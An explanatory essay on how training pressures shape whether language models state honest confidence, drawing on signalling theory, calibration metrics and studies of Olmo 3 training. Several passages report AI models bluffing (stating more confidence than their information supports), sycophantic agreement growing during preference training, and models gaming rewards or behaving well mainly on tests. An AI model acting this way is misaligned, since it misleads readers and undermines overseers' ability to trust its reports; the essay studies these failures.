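# What selection pressures produce honest confidence signals in trained models

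## What is an honest confidence signal, and how does training select for one?

A confidence signal is the part of an answer that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. Between people, it may be a tone of voice or an "I think". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, signal confidence with numbers ("95% sure"), with hedging phrases, or by declining to answer. These signals matter because the models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and readers often cannot check the reply. How reliable the signals are depends a good deal on training. Some methods produce a model whose confidence follows its chance of being right, while others produce one that presents guesses as knowledge. Signalling theory, developed by biologists and economists to explain why signals stay honest when a false one would benefit the sender, offers a way to explain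 the difference.

One example of rare knowledge in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) is which American television station first broadcast the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. If a model names a station and reports 95% confidence, what could make that number trustworthy?

Looking up the station would not show whether 95% was the right number to give. Even if the model is wrong, 95% may still have been right, since one such answer in twenty should be wrong. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, once a model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so the objective probability is 1 or 0. The 95% instead describes how likely the answer is given limited information. Researchers can test the model's confidence over many questions or compare it with whatever information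 the model had.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The 95% in the example is *stated confidence*, the level of certainty expressed in the model's output, as a number or in words. The model generates it like any other text, and nothing in how the model works forces it to agree with anything else.

Two other measures come from the model's probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then picking one. The product of the token probabilities in an answer such as "KVOS" or "Paris" is the probability the model assigned to that answer. Researchers usually adjust this for length. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that a long answer does not score lower just for being long.

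The probability a model assigns to a particular wording is still a poor guide to its confidence in the meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among the three wordings, even though they all name the same city. The researchers therefore ask the same question many times, group the replies by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 19 of 20 replies name the same television station, the model's confidence by this measure is 95%, regardless of the confidence it states.

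Kim and Kang's results make it hard to treat token probability as a model's true confidence and the other signals as reports of it. They took five open models and four question-answering datasets, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the token probability of that same answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt changed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. Written reasoning causes another problem. Damani and colleagues found that a model typically settles on an answer while it reasons, so the tokens of its final answer have a high probability almost regardless of how weak the reasoning was.

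### Calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten, and compute

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − c|

where n is the number of answers in a bin, N the number overall, a the share of answers in the bin that are right, and c their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

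*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating anything other than the true probability cannot improve the expected score.

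Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The table shows how it would score under four ways of stating its confidence, with the same answers each time.

| Confidence the model states | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every question | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
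| 99% on the same first 50, 95% on the other 50 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

If a model gets 45 of its first 50 answers right and 15 of the next 50, its overall accuracy is 60%. Always stating 100% confidence would make it overconfident by 40 points. If it always states 60%, its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't tell which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues use the same case, a constant 60%, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. Stating 90% for the first half and 30% for the second is just as well calibrated and far more useful, because the reader can rely on the first 50 answers and double-check the rest. It also improves the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15.

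The last row shows the reverse failure. Stating 99% and 95% ranks the answers in the same order as stating 90% and 30%, so AUROC is unchanged, but both numbers are misleading if taken at face value. A first-time user could not know that this model's "95%" means 30%, though someone who had studied the model for long enough could learn this.

Both failures appear in real measurements. Damani and colleagues tested a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.36, much like the last row of the table. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether each answer was right. Its calibration error was only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, not much better than assigning 60% confidence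 to every answer.

A model whose confidence poorly separates right answers from wrong ones must withhold many right answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so current models would face roughly these losses. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model should usually give an answer it doubts and express its uncertainty, which makes an honest confidence signal more important.

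### Honest and calibrated

An *honest report* is stated confidence that matches the model's own information about its chance of being right. A *bluff* is stated confidence higher than that information supports, including a guess presented as knowledge. Either can accompany a right or wrong answer, so honesty differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right.

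Suppose that, for the same 100 questions, repeated sampling gives 90% agreement on the first 50 and 30% on the others. The model then contains the information needed to tell the two groups apart. If it still states 60% every time, its calibration is perfect, but none of its reports are honest. It understates its confidence by 30 points on the first 50 questions and overstates it by 30 points on the others, and these errors cancel in the average.

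*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of mismatch. The score is 1 minus the average absolute difference, across the statements in a response, between the confidence the model expresses and its intrinsic confidence (here, the agreement among samples). Averaged over our 100 questions, with one statement in each answer, the constant 60% scores 0.7 and the constant 100% scores 0.6. Stating 90% and 30% scores a perfect 1. Under plain averaging, a model that is intrinsically sure of nearly everything would score well by always sounding sure, so researchers usually control for how often the model is intrinsically sure when they compute the score across a dataset.

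A report can also be honest but badly calibrated. Suppose a model's training data repeats a false story about where the series first aired, and the model names the same wrong station every time with 95% stated confidence. By the definition above, this is not bluffing. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them.

The definition is weakest at the phrase "own information", which has to be measured indirectly. The most common measure is agreement among samples, which counts a model as sure whenever its answers are consistent. Some other internal quantity might have marked the false story as doubtful, in which case the 95% was a bluff. Yona and colleagues conjecture that such a quantity is often missing. Any measured rate of honesty therefore depends on how the model's information is measured.

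This distinction matters for training because a developer can reward calibration only when they know which answers are right, but can reward a match between stated and intrinsic confidence using the model alone, even on questions with no answer key. A user relying on the 95% figure wants both an honest report and a model with good information.

### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage selects for something different. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name.

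Text prediction, or pretraining, is the first stage and by far the largest. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), learned to predict the next token in about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. This and some related training on selected data took about 47 days. Training reduces the loss, which depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This stage produces a *base model*.

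In supervised tuning, the model imitates examples of questions with good answers. It uses phrases such as "I'm not certain" more often when the examples contain more of them.

Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and shifts it towards the preferred one. A human or another model may choose which answer is preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for a large part of the Olmo 3 data, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, without judging the individual answers.

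The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts math problems or programming tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. We call this *accuracy-only training* because stated confidence does not affect the reward. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the three stages after pretraining took about nine days in total.

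According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training and train a tuned model directly on checkable rewards. Two models with equal accuracy may therefore have learned to talk about their confidence under quite different pressures.

### In what sense training selects

A *selection pressure* is a difference in reward, loss or adoption that makes one behaviour more common than another. Reinforcement learning looks a lot like selection. In a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question (eight, in one of the experiments below), and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

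In the simplest case the likeness is exact. Let a model have a few possible behaviours on some type of question, each with its own adjustable probability. Write p for the probability of one behaviour, r for its average reward, and R for the average reward over everything the model does. Then

dp/dt = p × (r − R)

Training makes a behaviour more common when it gets more reward than average and less common when it gets less. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, with behaviours in place of types in a population and reward in place of reproductive success.

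Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a short derivation of the replicator equation. Each behaviour has an adjustable score, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all behaviours. Under *natural policy gradient*, a form of reinforcement learning that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, each score rises at a rate equal to the behaviour's reward. Differentiating the probability then gives the replicator equation. An earlier paper, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), credits Bloembergen and colleagues (2015) with the equivalence between one learner's probabilities and the shares of types in a population, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) extended the update to neural networks.

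Suppose a model admits to guessing on 10% of the questions where it guesses and bluffs on the rest. Admissions earn an average reward of 0.8, and bluffs earn 0.6. The overall average is 0.62, so the share of admissions initially grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 per unit of training. The odds of an admission against a bluff multiply by a constant factor per unit, so admissions take about 11 units to go from 10% to 50% and another 11 to reach 90%. If the two rewards were swapped, bluffing would take over by the same arithmetic.

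A behaviour with p = 0 stays at zero however much reward it would have received. As *What Broke & Why* points out, reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. If a model never writes "30% sure", rewarding that phrase has no effect. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, say that many current models probably finish training without adopting tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them, and that their behaviour stays close to what pretraining left.

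The other consequence is that the replicator equation preserves the ratio between behaviours that earn the same reward. For example, if a model gives a correct answer sometimes with "I'm certain" and sometimes with "I think", and the reward depends only on the answer, the ratio between the two phrasings stays the same.

Most training uses the ordinary gradient instead of the natural gradient, so the replicator equation no longer holds exactly. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the behaviours with the highest reward still take over eventually. But when several behaviours tie for the highest reward and another earns less, the tied behaviour that started out most common increases its lead over the other tied ones. So if "I'm certain" was more common than "I think" at the start, its lead grows even though both earn the same reward. Rare behaviours also spread more slowly. With two behaviours,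 one with a 1% share grows at about 4% of its top speed under the replicator equation, but at under 0.2% with the ordinary gradient.

### Where the comparison with evolution gives out

The simplest case assumed that training could adjust each behaviour separately. Real models produce every behaviour from the same billions of parameters, so a change that makes one behaviour more likely also changes others. Traits that earn no reward can therefore spread along with traits that do, much as a neutral gene spreads when it sits next to a useful one.

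Barzdukas and colleagues first tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B; "Bob" did the opposite. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled questions, which were identical except for the label.

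In another version, the characters reasoned in either Chinese or English, and only the Chinese-reasoning character had learned to answer B-labelled questions. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to those questions, and Chinese reasoning on them rose from 42% to 97%. It also rose from 40% to 95% on A-labelled questions, which were not used in the reinforcement learning and on which Chinese reasoning was associated with refusing to answer.

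The researchers had tied these traits together on purpose, and they do not expect natural cases to be so neat. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a less artificial case, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user) more than doubled during preference training, and that later reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not undo the increase. A model could pick up a confident tone in the same way if the better answers in its training data also happen to sound more confident. It could then sound confident even on questions it can't answer well.

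Training also differs from natural selection in that a developer chooses what to reward, and can add a reward term for stated confidence partway through training if the model has begun to bluff. Animal breeding is a closer comparison. But developers can only reward what they can score. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that wherever violating the developer's intention gets more reward than following it, training pushes against that intention.

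Selection continues after training, when developers choose a few of the many versions they have trained. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised tuning at four learning rates (the size of each training step), evaluated the results, and chose which version to carry forward. Traits that these evaluations favour become more common in released models, even if training never explicitly rewarded them. This selection can favour honesty. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how a model that has learned to score well on the reward may fail a test held back from training, and so never be released. They add that developers who keep adjusting their training until the model passes the test may end up with one that behaves well mainly on the test.

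Users and publicity also exert selection pressure. Ettinger and colleagues write of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model judges the answers of others: "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it." They did not love the style of answer that scores well on it, but a small laboratory needs the attention. Yona and colleagues see a similar pressure on whether models answer at all. On a benchmark of short factual questions, most leading models seldom declined to answer and made many errors as a result. Yona and colleagues attribute this to providers' unwillingness to sacrifice correct answers to reduce wrong ones. A developer could therefore reward honest doubt throughout training and still lose users to a competitor whose model always answers.

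## What keeps a signal honest when bluffing would pay?

A model that always sounds certain can take users from a more candid one only while those users cannot tell its bluffs from knowledge. Similarly, a sickly peacock would attract more mates if he could grow a healthy male's tail, and a weak job applicant would earn more if employers mistook him for a strong one. Yet many tails and diplomas are informative. In signalling theory, a *signaller* has some *quality*, such as health or skill, that matters to a *receiver*, who cannot observe it directly and has to act on a signal. The signal is honest if the receiver can infer the quality from it. The theory compares payoffs to explain what stops low-quality signallers from copying the signal.

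### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are reliable because they are costly to produce. Such a signal is called a *handicap*. Penn and Számadó (2019) trace the history of this idea in *The Handicap Principle* and reject it. Zahavi argued that a long tail endangers a peacock, so a male who reaches breeding age with one has survived a test that weaker males fail. A peahen who chooses him gets a burdened mate but can be sure of his quality. Zahavi later added that signals have to be wasteful, since waste shows that the signaller has something to spare.

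Other biologists were unconvinced. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a choosy female's offspring inherit the burden along with the good genes. In the first mathematical models, choosy females gained no lasting advantage. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye.

The economist Michael Spence published a related argument in 1973. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how able the applicant is. Suppose that studying adds nothing to anyone's ability but takes able people less time and effort. Then a degree may be worth the effort only for the able, in which case employers can rely on it as a sign of ability. The argument depends on the signal being easier to get for people with more ability. Spence did not claim that the signal had to be wasteful.

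In 1977 Zahavi similarly suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, and that the same display burdens a healthy male less. In 1990 Alan Grafen turned this into a full model, in which males of every quality choose how much to advertise and females infer quality from the advertisement. In the stable outcome, better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that the handicap principle was right. Most of the field came to agree, and Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi.

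### The simplest condition for honesty

Suppose there are two kinds of signaller, good and poor, and that receivers give a benefit b to anyone who sends a strong signal. Let c(good) and c(poor) be the extra cost to each kind of sending the strong signal instead of a weak one. Only the good signallers send it if

c(good) < b < c(poor)

The table works this out for b = 10.

| Cost to good signallers | Cost to poor signallers | Good signaller's net gain | Poor signaller's net gain | Who sends the strong signal |
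|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Good only |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | −2 | Good only |
| −3 | 12 | 13 | −2 | Good only |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Everyone |
| 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | Nobody |

A signal stays honest when the benefit of sending it falls between its cost to good signallers and its cost to poor ones. In the first row, the signal is perfectly honest even though nobody incurs a cost. Good signallers can send it at no cost, and the cost of 12 deters poor signallers from sending it. In the third row, good signallers gain from sending the signal even without what receivers give them. In the last row, the cost to good signallers is highest, and receivers learn nothing because nobody sends the signal.

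A difference in benefits can also keep a signal honest. If everyone loses 5 units by signalling, but the response is worth 10 to good signallers and 3 to poor ones, only the good ones gain by sending the signal. For instance, a hungry chick and a full one may use the same energy begging, but the hungry one gains more from the meal.

Bacteria may be an example of the first row. Some species release a chemical that lets neighbours sense how many cooperating cells are nearby. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024) describes a simulation in which cooperating cells produced a baseline signal without losing fitness, while cells that faked it lost some. Faking cells survived only when signalling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and even then they were rare.

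### Why the cost at equilibrium does not matter

Penn and Számadó argue that biologists, including Grafen himself, misread Grafen's equations. The equations require that the *marginal* cost of a signal, such as the cost of growing an extra centimetre of tail, be lower for better males. They do not determine the *absolute* cost, which is the total cost of the tail a male has. That total is positive in Grafen's model only because he also assumed that the worst males bear no cost. This assumption may be realistic, but it does not follow from honesty.

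Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove the point in general. In their model, a signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, such as food. The receiver would like to give a signaller of that quality the amount ẑ. B(q, z) is the benefit of getting z, and the signaller usually wants more than ẑ. The *trade-off function* T(q, z) collects everything else that asking for z does to the signaller. Total fitness is

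w = B + T

Honesty is stable if w reaches its peak exactly at z = ẑ, so that the signaller does best by asking for what the receiver wants to give. Near that point, every trade-off function with this property has the form

T = D(q) − B′ × (z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε) × (z − ẑ)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. The second term cancels the gain from asking for slightly more. The third makes the honest request a peak instead of a trough. The first term, D(q), is what the signal costs or earns an honest signaller, and the conditions for honesty place no restriction on it.

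An example shows why. A chick of hunger q gains 10 from each unit of food, and its parent wants to give it exactly q units. Take ε = 1. Then

T = D(q) − 10 × (z − q) − (z − q)²

and adding the benefit 10z gives

w = 10q + D(q) − (z − q)²

A chick that asks for one unit too many gains 10 in food but loses 11. Its best request is q, whether D(q) is −5 (the chick loses 5 by begging honestly), zero (it loses nothing) or +5 (it gains 5 from the act of begging). D(q) doesn't affect the choice because it depends only on the chick's hunger, which begging cannot change.

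Here costs and benefits are added together, but in mate choice they usually multiply, because a male has to survive to breed. The terms of the trade-off function then depend on one another, but Számadó and colleagues show that honest signals can still be cost-free or even beneficial.

If this is right, measuring how much signals burden honest animals cannot explain why they are honest. The measured burdens are often small anyway. Studies cited by Számadó and colleagues found that a peacock's train does not hinder his movement, and that males with longer trains take off faster. Honesty depends instead on the burden a bluffer would bear, which is hard to observe because few animals bluff. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) notes that researchers might detect it only by making chicks beg more than their hunger warrants, since full chicks do not beg voluntarily.

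One experiment seems to favour the older view. *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) reports that blue jays signalled honestly when signalling took a lot of effort and stopped doing so when it took little. But making signals harder to produce can also make bluffing harder, so the result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. Each signaller was secretly of high or low quality and chose one of two symbols to send to a receiver, who then decided whether to hand over a resource worth 1,200 forints. Signallers always wanted the resource, while receivers succeeded only by giving it to high-quality signallers and refusing the others. The researchers independently varied whether high-quality signallers paid for the strong signal, sent it free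 or earned money from it, and how much more the strong signal cost than the weak one.

In the condition meant to produce honesty, the strong signal cost high-quality signallers 200 forints more than the weak one, and low-quality signallers 1,500 more, which exceeded the 1,200 at stake. Signals were honest, meaning they matched the signaller's quality, 71% of the time, compared with 56% when the strong signal cost both types 1,500 more and 49%, about chance, when the two signals cost the same. The price high-quality signallers paid for the strong signal made no significant difference. Honesty was 59% when they earned money from it, 57% when it was free and 60% when they paid.

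In the honest condition, the payoffs supported honesty, but not everyone learned to signal honestly within 20 rounds. By the last rounds, over 90% of low-quality signallers sent the weak signal, but only about 65% of high-quality ones had learned to send the strong one. Receivers made the right decision 58% of the time.

### What defenders of costly signalling reply

Grafen and two colleagues had already accepted that an honest signal may barely reduce the signaller's fitness. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) examines why some signals are so extravagant. The model starts from a *cue*, a trait that carries information but did not evolve to do so. Suppose better swallows fly best with longer tails. Females can then use tail length to judge males, and once they do, a male benefits from growing a tail longer than the length at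 which he flies best.

A male loses fitness when his tail departs from his own best length. A poor male who copies a good male's tail departs further from his best length than the good male does from his, so he loses more fitness. This difference is enough to keep the signal honest. How much males exaggerate depends on the slope β, which measures how quickly the best length rises with quality. With the model's other quantities set to 1, the exaggeration approaches 1/β for the best males. At a slope of 2 that is half a unit, which reduces their fitness by about 12% under the model's fitness formula. At a slope of 0.5 it is two units, which reduces it by about 86%. When the slope is shallow, poor males can imitate good ones with little loss of fitness, so good males have to exaggerate much more to stand out.

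Biernaskie and colleagues therefore place low-cost cues and high-cost handicaps at two ends of one scale, and argue that both stay honest because faking them is too costly. Számadó and colleagues reply that the scale should extend below zero cost to include signals that benefit the sender. They also want biologists to drop the term "costly signalling", which people confuse with Zahavi's claim about waste.

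Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call the theory. Both sides now hold that the potential cost of a bluff keeps signals honest. The critics' model is more general, but it leaves D(q) unspecified, so it cannot predict what an honest signal will cost. Biernaskie and colleagues can predict this cost, but only for traits that began as cues and would have a best value even without signalling.

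### Signals that are hard to fake, and signals that others police

Some signals need no deterrent because low-quality signallers cannot produce them. An *index signal* is hard to fake because its level depends causally on the quality it shows. The usual examples are the calls of toads and stags, which reveal body size, apparently because of how the animals' bodies produce sound. Spence had also used "indices" for attributes that an applicant cannot alter, such as height, and found them uninteresting for that reason.

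It is often hard to tell an index, which cannot be faked, from a signal that can be faked but only at some harm to the signaller. Some researchers thought weak stags were physically unable to roar like strong ones. Others replied that weak stags could do it but would suffer more for it. Penn and Számadó recommend calling a trait a *putative* index until someone has demonstrated the constraint. The distinction matters because a large enough reward can make faking worthwhile despite the harm.

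Other signals are easy to fake, but bluffers get caught and punished. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) describes the "status badges" of some sparrows, patches of plumage that show how well a bird fights. When other sparrows discover that a badge is misleading, they harass, fight or exclude its owner. A strong bird with the same badge has much less to fear. The badge itself may take almost no resources to produce, and only the response of other birds deters bluffing.

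Listeners can punish unreliable signalers without violence by ignoring them. Ground squirrels and vervet monkeys do this to individuals that often give unreliable signals, and people do it to unreliable advisers. Marsili notes that people also gossip, so one exposed bluff can damage a speaker's reputation with many who never heard it. A speaker who says "certainly" is more persuasive than one who says "maybe" and gains more credit if right, but loses more if wrong. Speakers therefore have a reason to save "certainly" for claims they can support.

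That reason is weaker when speakers are less likely to be held to account. They can phrase a claim so that they can later deny having made it, or repost a falsehood on social media and then say they never endorsed it. Either way, they keep much of the persuasive effect and escape part of the penalty.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a signal *cheap talk* if sending it takes no effort or resources, whether it is true or false, and lying brings no penalty. Cheap talk can still be honest if the sender and receiver want the same thing. For example, hikers sharing one map have no reason to mislead each other about the route. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the two sides have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but when their interests are directly opposed, messages carry no information.

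Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when the sender's and receiver's interests only partly align, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose an adviser knows the chance that their answer is right, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The listener wants to trust the answer exactly that much, while the adviser wants the listener to trust it 10 percentage points more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what they want. If listeners believed the stated numbers, an adviser with a 50% chance of being right would say 60%. Listeners would learn to discount the numbers, and advisers would raise them further, until exact numbers became meaningless.

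The coarse messages "below 30%" and "above 30%" can both stay honest. The listener responds to the first with 15% trust and to the second with 65%, the average of each range. An adviser at exactly 30% would like 40% trust. Both responses are 25 points away from that, so this adviser has no preference between the messages. Advisers below 30% prefer the first message and those above 30% prefer the second, so nobody gains by lying.

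The number of usable ranges depends on how far the adviser's interests diverge from the listener's. With a bias of 2 points, up to five ranges are possible. At 25 points or more, no message carries any information. Even when interests agree completely, babbling remains a possible equilibrium, because advisers have no reason to make their messages informative if listeners ignore them all.

### What a small cost of lying does

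Speakers usually have some reason not to lie, such as the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds a penalty for lying to the cheap-talk model. The penalty is smallest for the truth and rises at an increasing rate as the lie gets larger.

In Kartik's model, nearly everyone exaggerates even though lying is penalized. Receivers expect this and mark every claim down, so an honest sender would look worse than they are. Senders in the lower part of the range exaggerate by predictable amounts, so receivers can work out the truth. Near the top, this fails because nobody can claim more than 100%. The best senders all make the same maximum claim, which economists call *pooling*, and receivers cannot tell them apart.

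Applying Kartik's equations to the adviser above, with a lying cost of k times the square of the exaggeration, gives the following.

| Strength of lying cost, k | What an adviser with a 50% chance of being right claims | Which advisers claim 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | Those above about 62% |
| 1 | 60% | Those above about 86% |
| 4 | 52.5% | Those above about 96% |

With k = 1, a listener can read "60%" as 50% and lose no information. But "100%" could mean anything from 86% to certainty, and the listener's best guess is about 93%. Stronger penalties shrink both the exaggeration and the range of confidence levels reported as "100%", and weaker ones enlarge them. Kartik notes that a scale with no upper limit would allow a different report for every level of confidence. Because confidence stops at 100%, the most confident claims are the first to become ambiguous.

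The exaggeration is harmless only to listeners who know to correct for it. A newcomer who takes "60%" at face value trusts the adviser too much.

An experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) supports Kartik's model, which fitted the data best of the theories tested. Participants preferred sending free messages to spending money to back up their claims. As the interests of senders and receivers diverged, communication through free messages tended to break down, and senders with good news began paying to be believed.

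*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) considers senders who incur a penalty for departing from a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation model, rather than from the truth. Even a small penalty can support communication that reveals almost everything, though the senders exaggerate heavily. If the reference point is wrong, holding senders to it more strictly can pass on its errors instead of better information about the world.

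### When signals collapse, and when they stay partly honest

Signals stop being honest when bluffers gain more than they lose. In the two-type example, suppose poor signallers lose only 4 by sending the strong signal, instead of 12, while the benefit stays at 10. If receivers still respond to every strong signal, all the poor signallers will send it. The loss can shrink because faking gets easier or because receivers can no longer check. A sparrow's badge, for example, would deter nobody if other sparrows never tested it.

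Suppose receivers gain 1 by responding to a good signaller and lose 1 by responding to a poor one, and that 30% of signallers are good. Once everyone sends the strong signal, responding brings an average loss of 0.4, so receivers stop. The signal then brings no benefit, and nobody has a reason to keep it honest. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (2025) finds this in a model of plants that warn their neighbours of attack. A plant can gain by giving false alarms because they make its competitors waste resources on defence. But false alarms also favour neighbours that ignore alarms, so the dishonesty does not last.

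The same example also has what biologists call a *hybrid equilibrium*, in which some poor signallers bluff. If receivers respond to 40% of strong signals, a poor signaller expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 from a bluff, which equals the cost of bluffing, so bluffing leaves it no better or worse off. If three in seven poor signallers bluff, half of all strong signals come from good signallers, and receivers do equally well whether or not they respond. Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour. A strong signal raises the chance that the signaller is good from 30% to 50%, so it is informative but far from conclusive.

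If 80% of signallers are good, receivers who respond to every strong signal gain 0.8 and lose 0.2 on average, so they keep responding even when every poor signaller bluffs. The signal then carries no information, but bluffing can last indefinitely because most signallers are good.

Field measurements suggest that partial honesty is common. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) studied spotless starlings, whose chicks beg more intensely the longer they go without food. In wild broods, posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long a chick had gone unfed, although biologists often take a correlation between begging and hunger as evidence of a precise signal. Begging distinguished very hungry chicks from recently fed ones but gave little information about those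 in between.

A model of a stable, honest equilibrium also doesn't show that a population will reach it. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest or partly honest equilibria may exist alongside the honest one, and that their equations don't describe how signallers reach any of them.

### Applying the theory to a language model

For a language model, the parts of the theory correspond roughly as follows.

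| In signalling theory | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Quality | The chance of being right on this question |
| Signal | Stated confidence |
| Receiver | The grader during training, and the reader after release |
| Benefit of a strong signal | Higher reward, or more trust and use |
| Cost of a bluff | Whatever the model or its developer loses when a confident answer proves wrong |

A peacock's tail signals the health of the whole bird, while a model's confidence signals how likely a particular answer is to be right. The same model may be 95% likely to be right about a capital city and 20% likely to be right about an obscure television series, so an honest model has to vary its confidence from question to question.

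Stated confidence cannot be a handicap, because "I'm certain" and "I'm guessing" take about the same amount of computation to produce, and neither is harder to write when the answer is wrong. Lengthening the confident phrase would not help, since the extra words would take the same computation on every question, as in the last two rows of the first table. If stated confidence is honest, the reason must be the consequences of the statement or a causal link between the statement and what the model knows.

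A single scoring rule can encourage confidence in answers that are likely to be right and discourage it in answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a confident answer earns 10 points more than a hedged one but loses 15 if it turns out to be wrong. The expected penalty is 1.5 points for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and 12 for one with a 20% chance. The benefit of 10 falls between them, so confidence raises the expected score on the first question and lowers it on the second. The grader doesn't need to know the model's chance of being right in advance, only to check the answer afterwards, because weaker answers incur the penalty more often. If nobody checks, wrong answers go unpenalized and confidence raises the score on every question.

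This rule would still encourage some weak answers to be given confidently, because confidence is rewarded on average whenever the chance of being right is above one third. A penalty therefore works only if it is the right size.

During training, a model's "interest" is in effect whatever the reward favours. If the reward matched what a reader gains from an accurate statement of confidence, the model and the reader would share an interest, like the hikers with one map, and the model's words could be fully informative even with no penalty for exaggerating. If the reward is slightly higher for sounding sure, the cheap-talk and lying-cost models predict exaggeration, with many answers crowded at the top of the confidence scale. Training may not settle exactly where those models do, but they show which behaviour the reward favours.

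Stated confidence is not an index by default, because it has no causal tie to what it reports. Such a tie would make it more like a stag's roar. Agreement among repeated samples is a cue in the biological sense, at least until someone rewards the model for it. Biernaskie and colleagues predict that a cue becomes a signal, and selection starts to exaggerate it, once the sender benefits from the receiver's response. Whether any measure of a model's confidence would resist that pressure depends on how the model works internally.

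Even if a model's statement perfectly reflected its own information, the model would still pass any errors in that information on to the reader, as Bertomeu's senders do when their reference point is mistaken.
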